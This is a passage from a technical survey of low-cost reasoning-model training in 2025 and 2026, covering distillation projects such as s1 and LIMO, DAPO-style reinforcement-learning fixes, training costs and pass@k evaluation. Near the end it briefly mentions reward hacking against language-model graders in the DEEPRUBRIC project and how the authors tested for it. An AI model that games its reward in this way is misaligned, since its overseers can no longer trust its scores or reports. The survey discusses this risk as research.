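Within days of R1's release, the start-up Bespoke Labs made *Bespoke-Stratos* by following the Sky-T1 recipe with R1 as the teacher. R1 produced the new data in an hour and a half. With the same number of examples, the score on AIME rose 20 points over Sky-T1's, to 63.3%. Most of the improvement probably came from the better teacher, although Bespoke Labs also changed the answer checker. NovaSky's rule-based checker often failed to recognise correct answers, and replacing it with a language model raised the share of solutions kept from 25% to 73%.

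### How s1 got by with 1,000 problems

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), mainly at Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest way to produce strong reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a public collection of maths problems, and others came from old AIME papers, science olympiads and law-school admission tests. The group added 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a trace and an answer for each question.

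The group then removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted every remaining question, and the group dropped any that either model solved, leaving 24,496. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts and sorted the questions by subject. The group had already set aside 384 questions from sources it considered especially good. To choose the rest, it repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces. The final 1,000 questions cover 50 subjects.

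Muennighoff and colleagues did not discard wrong answers, although the usual procedure does. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the final traces correct. They kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, whether or not it reached the right answer.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. The original model scored 26.7% in the group's own comparison.

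To test whether careful selection mattered, the group trained the same student on other sets. The student scored 36.7% after training on 1,000 random questions and 26.7%, no better than the untrained student, after training on a set chosen only for variety of subject. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 raised the score to 53.3% but used 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. The group concluded that the extra data brought no substantial gain, but its estimate of the effect ranges from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The test had only 30 problems, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from more data.

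### Budget forcing

Budget forcing controls how long a model like s1-32B reasons, without further training. The model normally writes a special marker when it has finished reasoning, then gives its answer. The software can insert the marker early to make the model answer, or block the marker and add the word "Wait" to make it keep reasoning. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

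Blocking the marker four times raised s1-32B's score from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. The benefit levelled off after about six times, and blocking the marker too often made the model repeat itself. With the marker blocked twice, adding "Wait" raised the AIME 2024 score to 53.3%, while adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing left it at 50.0%. The difference is one problem, so the choice of word may not matter.

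Muennighoff and colleagues also drew answers repeatedly until one came in under a length limit, and accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suspect that the model was often on the right track from the start in short answers, while long ones contain more mistakes and backtracking.

A week after releasing s1, the group had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. Budget forcing added nothing to either score. Changing the teacher nearly doubled the AIME 2025 score, a far larger gain than budget forcing had brought.

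### What the "$50" paid for

In February 2025, SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) and similar reports made s1 famous for its price. Muennighoff explained that the figure was an estimate from the running time and the number of chips, according to Mauran, in *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*. The calculation is short:

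16 chips × 26/60 hours ≈ 6.9 GPU-hours

The run cost about $21 at Sky-T1's rate of $3 per GPU-hour, and would cost less than $50 even at $7 per GPU-hour. The headline is therefore accurate for one successful training run, but that run was a small part of the work.

The price leaves out the student. Alibaba paid to pre-train Qwen2.5-32B and then gave it away.

It also leaves out the cost of the teacher's answers. For *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site, ran R1 on its own H100 chips and got 15 to 25 answers per GPU-hour. At that rate, 1,000 answers take 40 to 67 GPU-hours and cost about $120 to $200, several times as much as fine-tuning on them. Answers to all 59,029 of s1's original questions would have cost roughly $7,000 to $12,000 if the group had run R1 itself. The group used Google's model instead, but The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival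 in half an hour* points out that Google's terms forbid customers to use Gemini's programming interface to develop competing models.

The group's discarded experiments add to the cost. Training on the full 59,000 examples used about $1,200 worth of computing, 56 times as much as the well-known run, and the group trained several other comparison models. Salaries and the marking by Claude would add more.

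However, most of these costs fall only on the first group. Muennighoff and colleagues published their questions, traces, code and model, so anyone repeating the result could start from the finished set of 1,000 examples and pay little more than the $21.

### Why so few examples were enough

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept 817 that strong models, including R1, often failed to solve. For each problem they gathered solutions from R1, other models and human experts, and chose those with a clear structure and frequent checking. Training on this set raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%.

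Ye and colleagues argue that modern base models have already absorbed a great deal of mathematics during pre-training, so fine-tuning does not have to teach it. They argue that a model also needs room to work through a hard problem in writing, and that a few hundred long, well-organised examples, which they call "cognitive templates", are enough to show it how to use that room. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that the student already has the ability to reason and that fine-tuning activates it.

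The best evidence for the first part is a test in which Ye and colleagues trained an older Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. Its pre-training data were weaker, especially in mathematics and code, and it scored only 10.0% after training on the examples. Ye and colleagues don't report its earlier score, so the size of its gain is unknown, but the examples clearly did not make up for its weaker pre-training.

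Other results suggest that the student learns a way of working more than it learns mathematics. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 100,000 conventional worked solutions from NuminaMath, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. When they kept the problems the same and varied only the quality of the solutions, the model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher than the one trained on the worst. *Style over Substance* (2025) reports that students trained on traces designed to reach wrong conclusions still improved substantially, as long as the traces kept a consistent reasoning style. A student can hardly learn correct mathematics from such traces, but it can pick up habits such as checking a step or trying another approach. This would also explain why s1 worked although almost half of its traces were wrong.

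Ye and colleagues go further and suggest that a few examples could activate any sophisticated reasoning ability if pre-training has supplied the knowledge. They tested this mainly on mathematics. If they are right, a cheap copy could gain a dangerous skill only when its base model already contained most of the relevant knowledge.

Nearly all the students in these projects were Qwen2.5 models, which have had unusually heavy training in mathematics, and Qwen1.5's low score is a reason to expect less from other models. Smaller students also improved less. NovaSky saw only modest improvements at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter student rose only from 10% to 20% on AIME. Ye and colleagues found that harder training problems gave better results, but they took the hardest set from past AIME papers. Those problems were also the most similar to the test, so it is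 unclear whether difficulty or similarity produced the better results.

Some training sets contained test questions. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) searched the public data sets for problems that matched common tests exactly or differed only in their numbers. They found 125 matches with MATH500 in Bespoke Labs' training set, 244 in s1's original pool and 3 in its final set of 1,000, but none in LIMO. High MATH500 scores therefore deserve some suspicion. They found no matches with AIME 2024 or 2025 in any of the sets.

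### Larger training sets

DeepSeek's own distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, had scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Both s1 and LIMO scored well below that, and several groups tried to close the gap with more data.

Hugging Face set out to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not released. In February 2025 it had R1 write two solutions to each of 400,000 problems, using up to 512 chips. At 15 to 25 solutions per GPU-hour, those 800,000 traces required about 32,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours, worth $95,000 to $160,000 at Sky-T1's rate. (DeepSeek had reported only 5,000 GPU-hours for creating R1's fine-tuning data, so an experienced operator can apparently do this much more cheaply.)

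Hugging Face's first 7-billion-parameter student model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 43.3% for DeepSeek's model of the same size in the same test. A later version, trained on 350,000 reasoning traces, caught up with DeepSeek's model. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* reports 52.7% for the later version and 51.3% for DeepSeek's model, averaged over 64 attempts per problem.

In March, Wen and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Qiyuan Tech, outscored DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 76,000 mathematics problems, then on the 3,000 hardest, and then on pairs of right and wrong answers to make the right ones more probable, before merging several versions of the model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.6% to 69.0% after the first step and to 76.6% by the end. On AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba had released the Qwen model,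 accuracy rose from 13.6% to 64.6%, so memorised test problems cannot explain the improvement. Training on the 3,000 hardest problems lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 64.3% to 60.6%, a sign that concentrating on mathematics somewhat reduced the model's ability in science.

Wen and colleagues put the cost at $1,000 for six hours on 12 H800 chips, but those 72 GPU-hours would cost only about $200. They may have meant 12 machines with eight chips each, which would give 576 GPU-hours and roughly the stated price.

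Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) published the most systematic work, *OpenThoughts*, in June. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices about training data matter, usually training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,600 examples. Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. Asking the teacher for 16 solutions to each question was a good way to enlarge the data set.

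Two of their findings contradicted common practice. First, discarding wrong answers brought no significant benefit. For mathematics, training on a random half of the traces worked at least as well as training on a half chosen by any of the filters, perhaps because filters remove many of the hardest problems, where the teacher fails most often. Second, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 was the stronger model, outscoring it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on another science test.

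Guha and colleagues then applied the best choices to 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. An earlier version trained on 114,000 examples had scored 29.3% and 25.3%. Better selection accounts for part of the improvement, but larger sets also gave higher scores at every stage of the project. The experiments were expensive too, since a thousand runs of 31,600 examples add up to about 26 times as many examples as the final set contains.

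The table lists the main projects. The students with 32 billion parameters are all Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Model (2025) | Teacher | Student | Examples | Stated training cost | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (January) | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | $450 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos (January) | R1 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | Not stated | 63.3 |
| s1 (January) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5, 32B | 1,000 | Under $50 | 50.0, or 56.7 with budget forcing |
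| LIMO (February) | R1, other models and people | Qwen2.5, 32B | 817 | Not stated | 57.1 |
| Open-R1 (February) | R1 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 94,000 problems | Not stated | 36.7 |
| Light-R1 (March) | R1 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 79,000 | $1,000 | 76.6 |
| OpenThinker3 (June) | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.2 million | Not stated | 69.0 |

The groups tested models in different ways, so small gaps between scores in the last column mean little. The untrained 32-billion-parameter student scored from 16.5% to 26.7%, depending on who tested it.

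After training on about a thousand examples, a strong student model beat o1-preview on AIME, and tens of thousands of examples brought it close to R1. Gains on science questions were smaller. On GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter student models scored between 57% and 67%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

The teacher's ability limited the student less than researchers had expected in 2024. Open R1 reports that a 32-billion-parameter student trained on R1's solutions to programming-contest problems can outperform R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. This is a narrow test, and the student had specialised in that kind of problem. Still, a developer who tests only the teacher may underestimate what a specialised student can do.

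### Letting the teacher grade the student's own attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student model trains only on the teacher's text, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. When it later makes an error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and further errors tend to follow.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solution and the teacher grade every token of it. In its usual form, training reduces

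L(θ) = E[ Σₜ log( π_θ(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_T(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

where y is the student's own answer, π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher. If the two give a token the same probability, its term is zero. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the term is log 50, or about 3.9, and training discourages the student from writing it there. GRPO produces one score for a whole answer, while this method produces a separate judgement on each of several thousand tokens.

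The teacher has to supply probabilities for text it did not write. Anyone can compute these with an open-weight model, but not with a commercial service that returns only finished text, so the method makes open-weight teachers more valuable to a small group.

Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its Qwen3 models in 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists a score of 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours of this training, compared with 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $5,400 instead of $54,000, not counting the cost of the teacher model.

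Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced the approach outside Alibaba. The American company first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 answers from a teacher model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from smaller runs, the company estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%, though nobody ran that training. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute for a group that already had the examples and 30 times less for one that had to generate them with a teacher model.

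Two researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, produced one of the stronger results from a small group in 2026. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) found that about 30% of the tokens with the highest loss mostly reflected differences in wording, not in reasoning. Their method looks at the next stretch of text to identify where the student's reasoning really departs from the teacher's, then spreads the correction over several tokens. It raised the score on AIME 2024 from 60.0% to 63.3%, a gain of one problem, and on AIME 2025 from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of two. Light-R1 had reached higher scores on both exams in March 2025 with ordinary distillation and preference training.

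*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives reason for caution about gains of this size. It describes an apparent improvement of 11.7 points on AIME 2024 that shrank to 0.8 when the testers accepted only answers in the required format. The first checker had taken the last number in each response, and responses were often cut off before the end.

Some researchers have tried to do without a stronger teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as the teacher, which is given extra information such as a correct solution, and as the student, which is given only the question. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) audits this method on five recent mathematics contests. In one set of runs, the model's average score with its long-reasoning mode on was 60.4% before training and at most 60.8% at the checkpoints after 20, 40 and 60 steps. With that mode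 off, the average fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

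## Open reinforcement-learning recipes, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs no teacher model, so a small developer might use it to reach abilities that no published model has. But outsiders lacked DeepSeek's training code and data, so they first had to find out whether they could make the method work.

### TinyZero

Four days after R1's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an early success with *TinyZero*, which applied R1-Zero's method to a puzzle from the television game show *Countdown*. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 10 can make 34 as 4 × 6 + 10. A computer can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind and check any answer instantly.

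The group trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest only guessed an answer and stopped. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to try a combination, check the result and try another if it failed. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on two chips cost less than $30, the price of about 10 GPU-hours at Sky-T1's rate of $3 per GPU-hour.

The group reproduced the way checking and retrying can emerge from reinforcement learning, but cautioned that it had shown this only on Countdown, not on reasoning in general. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented this much narrower result as a copy of R1. Still, anyone who could rent two chips for an afternoon could now run the whole training loop and experiment with it.

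### Repairing GRPO for competition mathematics

Competition mathematics was harder to replicate. The obvious target for outsiders was DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, which had reached 47% on AIME 2024 without a teacher model. Researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got 30% when they tried ordinary GRPO on the same base model, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. *DAPO* (March 2025) lists the problems they found and the score after each successive fix.

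| Fault | Repair | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 30 |
| Training punished answers that hit the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound | Ignore those answers | 36 |
| The model's answers became nearly identical | Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Answers ran too long | Add a penalty that grows near the limit | 41 |
| Tokens in long answers counted for too little | Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
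| Groups with all answers right or all wrong taught nothing | Replace those groups | 50 |

At the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token's probability can rise by at most a fifth before the model writes a new batch of answers. A token with a probability of 0.9 can therefore rise all the way to 1, but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. As a result, unusual steps became more likely only slowly, and familiar ones came to dominate. The ByteDance team raised the upper limit to 0.28 but left the lower limit at 0.2, because a looser lower limit would let training eliminate unlikely tokens altogether. DeepSeek's much looser upper limit of 10, which it disclosed six months later, was probably one of the missing details.

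GRPO handles long answers poorly because it usually averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so the model is penalized little for pages of repetitive nonsense and learns little from good steps in long solutions. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, but it made training more stable and kept answer length under better control.

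The largest gain came from discarding questions on which all 16 answers were right or all 16 were wrong. As the model improved, it got every answer right on more questions, which left fewer useful ones for each update. DAPO keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch with mixed results. The model has to write extra answers, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that this requires more computation. In the ByteDance team's runs, training still reached the same accuracy sooner.

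The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

DAPO's final score beat DeepSeek's by three points, or about one AIME problem, with half as many updates. The 20-point gain over ordinary GRPO is far more convincing, since the team averaged 32 attempts at each problem. The table cannot show how much each fix contributes on its own, because the team added them in a single order.

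A few days after DAPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced two biases to divisions in the GRPO formula. Dividing by an answer's length favours shorter correct answers. It also favours longer wrong ones, because the penalty per token shrinks as the answer grows. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which observers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, may therefore have been padding in wrong answers.

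The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, GRPO assigns an advantage of 3.87 to a single right answer, but 1.73 to each of four right answers. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.75. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Accuracy stayed about the same, but wrong answers stopped getting longer, which saves computing time. They used the method to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3% in 27 hours on eight older Nvidia A100 chips. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes the importance of the length bias in GRPO, where the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO,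 a later method that applies the clipping limit to whole answers instead of single tokens.

### Returning to plain PPO

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua and the Chinese company StepFun, tried to find out how much of the training setup was necessary. They went back to PPO, the older method with a separate value model. They dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which had slowed training and lowered scores in their tests. They also dropped the reward for correct format, because the base model learned the format quickly without it.

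PPO has two settings, γ and λ, that govern how a reward at the end of an answer affects the tokens before it. Practitioners usually set at least one below 1. Hu and colleagues set both to exactly 1, and the formula for the advantage of token t then reduces to

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the final reward and V(sₜ) is the value model's prediction just before that token. A lower γ shrinks the reward with every token that separates it from the end. At 0.999, for instance, the reward for a 5,000-token answer would have less than 1% of its value at the first token, which discourages long reasoning. In the group's tests, λ = 0.95 also made training less stable than λ = 1.

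The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 47.0% and 55.0% for DeepSeek's experiment on the same base model. These near-identical scores show that neither GRPO nor DAPO's fixes to it are needed to match DeepSeek's result.

Hu and colleagues also emphasise that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but their model wrote roughly twice as many answers as DeepSeek's. Each of their steps used 8,192 answers, for a total of about 9.8 million over 1,200 steps, while each of DeepSeek's updates used 512. By the same count, DAPO learned from about 2.6 million answers, not including those it discarded, so its saving is more likely to be real.

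The plain recipe worked much less well on small models. AIME 2024 scores were 17.9% at 7 billion parameters, 3.5% at 1.5 billion and 1.0% at 0.5 billion.

### Starting from a distilled model

Small models did far better when reinforcement learning followed distillation. In *DeepScaleR* (2025), Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley estimated that replicating R1's training setup would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training would run for about 8,000 steps, and most of the difficulty came from the length of the answers, which could exceed 32,000 tokens.

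Training DeepScaleR took only 3,800 A100-hours, which cost about $4,500. The group started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It also limited answers to 8,000 tokens at first, then to 16,000 and finally to 24,000, so that the model's early mistakes used less compute. According to Ollama's *DeepScaleR*, a copy of the model's description, the AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. It was 33% at the end of the 8,000-token stage.

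Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), in *Tina*, started from the same distilled model and reduced the cost to a few dollars. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W₀. With LoRA the layer computes

W₀x + ABx

where A is tall and narrow, B is short and wide, and training changes only these two. If W₀ has 1,500 rows and 1,500 columns, full training adjusts 2.25 million numbers. At Tina's standard width of 32, A and B together contain 96,000. The group trained on two L40S chips, which rent for about $1 an hour each. The best version cost $9, including its final test, and all the experiments in the paper cost $798.

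Tina's low cost is better supported than its headline score. The best version scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, but the group had picked it from 17 checkpoints by their results on the same tests. The next checkpoint, 50 steps later, scored 20.0%. For another version, trained on DeepScaleR's problems, the group also averaged ten attempts. Its score fell from 43.3% to 37.0%, while the distilled starting model's rose from 23.3% to 29.0%, which reduced the gain from 20 points to 8.

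DeepScaleR matched Tina's 37.0% in the same ten-attempt test, though its developers report a higher figure. Across seven tests, both models were only about 2.5 points better than the distilled model they started from. So the cheap run matched the expensive one, but neither improved the model much outside AIME. Longer training would not have helped Tina either, since the sister version's averaged AIME score halved between steps 1,000 and 2,500.

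The strongest result from a small budget came from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social-media company, in November 2025. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which cost $7,800 to train. It scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, up from 4.3% for its base model.

The company first did its own distillation, aiming for a variety of solutions. It tested successive checkpoints on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and for each subject kept the one with the highest pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. It then averaged the parameters of these four models. It expected reinforcement learning to benefit from a wider range of solutions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it gave the most weight to questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. It trained the model on mathematics first, with a limit of 16,000 and then 32,000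 tokens, and afterwards on code.

Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, against 70.0% for the original R1. DeepSeek's own figure for R1 was 75%, so it is safer to call this a draw. Even a draw is remarkable, because VibeThinker has about one four-hundredth as many parameters. VibeThinker also led R1 by 50.4% to 41.7% on another 2025 contest, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small models remain considerably worse than large ones on tests of general knowledge.

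| Model | Parameters | Already distilled from R1 at the start? | GPU-hours | Cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | No | 147,000 (H800) | $294,000 | 79.8 | 70 to 75 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | Yes | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 | 43.1 | 25.7 |
| Dr. GRPO model | 7 billion | No | 216 (A100) | About $250 | 43.3 | Not given |
| Tina, best version | 1.5 billion | Yes | About 8 (L40S) | $9 | 43.3 | 26.7 |
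| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | No, but its developer distilled it first | 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 | 80.3 | 74.4 |

The Dr. GRPO cost assumes the hourly price implied by DeepScaleR's figures. DeepScaleR's AIME 2025 score comes from Wang and colleagues. None of the costs includes pre-training. DeepScaleR and Tina also started from a model already distilled from R1, and did not pay for that earlier reasoning training. Their costs are therefore for improving a small reasoning model, which is much cheaper than creating one from a base model.

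### Shared data, software and base models

Each of these groups could start from work that others had released for free. The best version of Tina, for example, was trained on 7,000 problems that the Open-RS project had selected from the data sets for s1 and DeepScaleR. Tina's software and most of its settings came from Open-RS and Hugging Face's Open R1, so the group spent almost nothing on tuning.

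Training problems need reliable answers, and later groups can reuse published sets instead of preparing their own. The DAPO team released 17,000 mathematics problems whose answers are all whole numbers. When an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model reworded the question to ask for a + b + c, so that a simple program could check it. Hu and colleagues found that gains soon stopped when they trained only on a standard academic set of 7,500 problems. They assembled 129,000 problems, largely from public collections, and published 57,000.

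Zhang and colleagues mapped how popular mathematics datasets reuse one another's data and found that many draw on NuminaMath. This reuse also spreads mistakes. If a popular dataset accidentally includes a test question, that question can end up in the training data of many models whose developers never saw the original source.

Training libraries saved at least as much effort. In every step of reinforcement learning, software has to produce thousands of long answers, score them and update the model, often across dozens of chips. The open-source library verl, which both TinyZero and DAPO use, coordinates these jobs. By July 2025, *UloRL* (2025) had combined verl with three of DAPO's changes to train models on extremely long answers. DeepScaleR's developers packaged their recipe in their own library, rLLM, with a script that prepares the problems and instructions for each stage. They also used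 an extension of verl to train a small programming model, described in Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*.

The choice of base model mattered most. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of eight attempts was right. Qwen2.5 models did best, ahead of even the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. They also answered questions readily without the special prompt that other base models needed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs in pre-training, which would make these models less "raw" than the term "base model" suggests. That would partly explain why most copies of R1-Zero used Qwen2.5, and it is a reason to doubt that the same recipes would work as well on other models. In a separate experiment, extra pre-training on mathematics let a small Llama model reach a higher level through reinforcement learning.

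### SU-01 and olympiad proofs

By May 2026, an open recipe had reached a much harder standard. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents SU-01, a mixture-of-experts model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Olympiad problems require full proofs, so a program cannot mark them by comparing final answers.

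The group began with P1-30B-A3B, a reasoning model already good at physics and mathematics. It fine-tuned this model on 338,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much stronger open-weight model. In some examples, the stronger model checked a proof or repaired a faulty one. Each pass through the data began with the examples least like P1-30B-A3B's own writing. In trial runs, this order preserved the model's existing skills far better than random order.

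Reinforcement learning then took just 200 steps. The first 96 used problems with checkable answers. In the remaining 104, another DeepSeek model, DeepSeekMath-V2, graded each complete solution on whether the proof was valid. When the model being trained failed most of its attempts at a problem, the group gave it some of the faulty proofs to correct. The group also saved rare successes on hard problems and reused them in later steps.

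Scores on two sets of olympiad problems show what each stage contributed. Fine-tuning lowered the share of correct final answers from 69% to 60% but raised the score on advanced proofs from 6% to 15%. Training on checkable answers then raised these scores to 77% and 25%. Training on judged proofs left the final-answer score almost unchanged but raised the proof score to 38%, so a developer who tested only final answers would have missed the effect of this last stage.

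SU-01 earned 21 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it wrote one solution per problem, enough for a bronze medal. It needed much more computing power when answering to reach the gold-medal line of 35. It drafted a proof, searched it for errors and rewrote it, and accepted a proof only after it had passed the model's own check five times in a row. It could make up to ten such runs on a problem. A typical first draft on the USA Mathematical Olympiad was 106,000 tokens long. The same procedure raised its score on the 2026 USA olympiad from 15 to 35, equal to the best of 340 human competitors. Human experts marked the proofs for both higher scores. The 2026 contest is the better evidence, because the starting model and the teacher both date from 2025 and cannot have memorised the contest's problems.

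SU-01's recipe is small for its field. The model generated about 205,000 answers during reinforcement learning, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Nemotron-Cascade 2, an Nvidia model the same size as SU-01, used about 26.6 million fine-tuning examples, nearly 80 times as many as SU-01. SU-01's training still needed 64 chips for reinforcement learning and another 32 to run the proof judge, which is too many for a hobbyist but within reach of a well-funded university laboratory.

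It also relied on other developers' models at every stage. Besides the starting model, the teacher and the proof judge, the group used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to check answers that simple rules could not match. The low cost of SU-01 therefore reflects the quality of open-weight models in 2026 as much as the training method.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning puzzles can improve results in other subjects. Hu and colleagues used only these problems to train a 32-billion-parameter base model, which then scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic fields. Alibaba's general-purpose version of the same base model scored 69.2%.

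SU-01's results were more mixed. Its reinforcement learning used only mathematics and physics, although its fine-tuning examples included other sciences. On a set of olympiad-style science questions, its chemistry score rose from 57.5% to 69.4%, but its biology score fell from 27.5% to 25.0%. On harder, research-style questions, its biology score rose from zero to 15%. Scores on that test move in steps of five points, so the rise probably represents three questions. Li and colleagues describe these results as strong transfer to untrained sciences, which is reasonable for chemistry, but the biology evidence is too limited and inconsistent to support that description.

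Other groups have applied the methods to tasks without a single right answer. *Writing-Zero* (2025) discusses DAPO-style training for writing, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) uses a version of DAPO to train a model to understand short video dramas.

The best-documented case is *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for documents and write long research reports with citations. For each training task, a language model broke a broad topic into narrower questions, found documents that answered them, and used this material to write the assignment and a marking scheme. During training, another language model marked each report from 0 to 4 on every point of the scheme. The weighted average of these marks made up half of the reward, and the rest depended on format, citations and the use of search.

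Training took about 750 A100-hours, or roughly $900 at DeepScaleR's rate, plus the cost of having larger models prepare about 9,000 tasks. The trained model matched or surpassed DR Tulu-8B, a comparable open model trained with about 13 times as many GPU-hours, and narrowed the gap to OpenAI's commercial research tool. A cheap recipe can therefore work where a language model has to grade the outputs. The main risk is reward hacking, which had led DeepSeek to avoid such judges for R1-Zero. Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this risk by testing their model on three outside benchmarks with live web search, which it had not used in training.

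## Does cheap training add ability or bring out what was there?

A model that fails a problem before training and solves it afterwards may have learned something new, or it may already have been able to solve the problem in, say, one of every hundred tries, and training made success reliable. Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters for safety testing because a careful tester could find an ability that was already there in the base model before any further training.

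### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 64 attempts will include at least one success about 96% of the time, because 0.95⁶⁴ is about 0.04.

Testers don't know p, and making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. They therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

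pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

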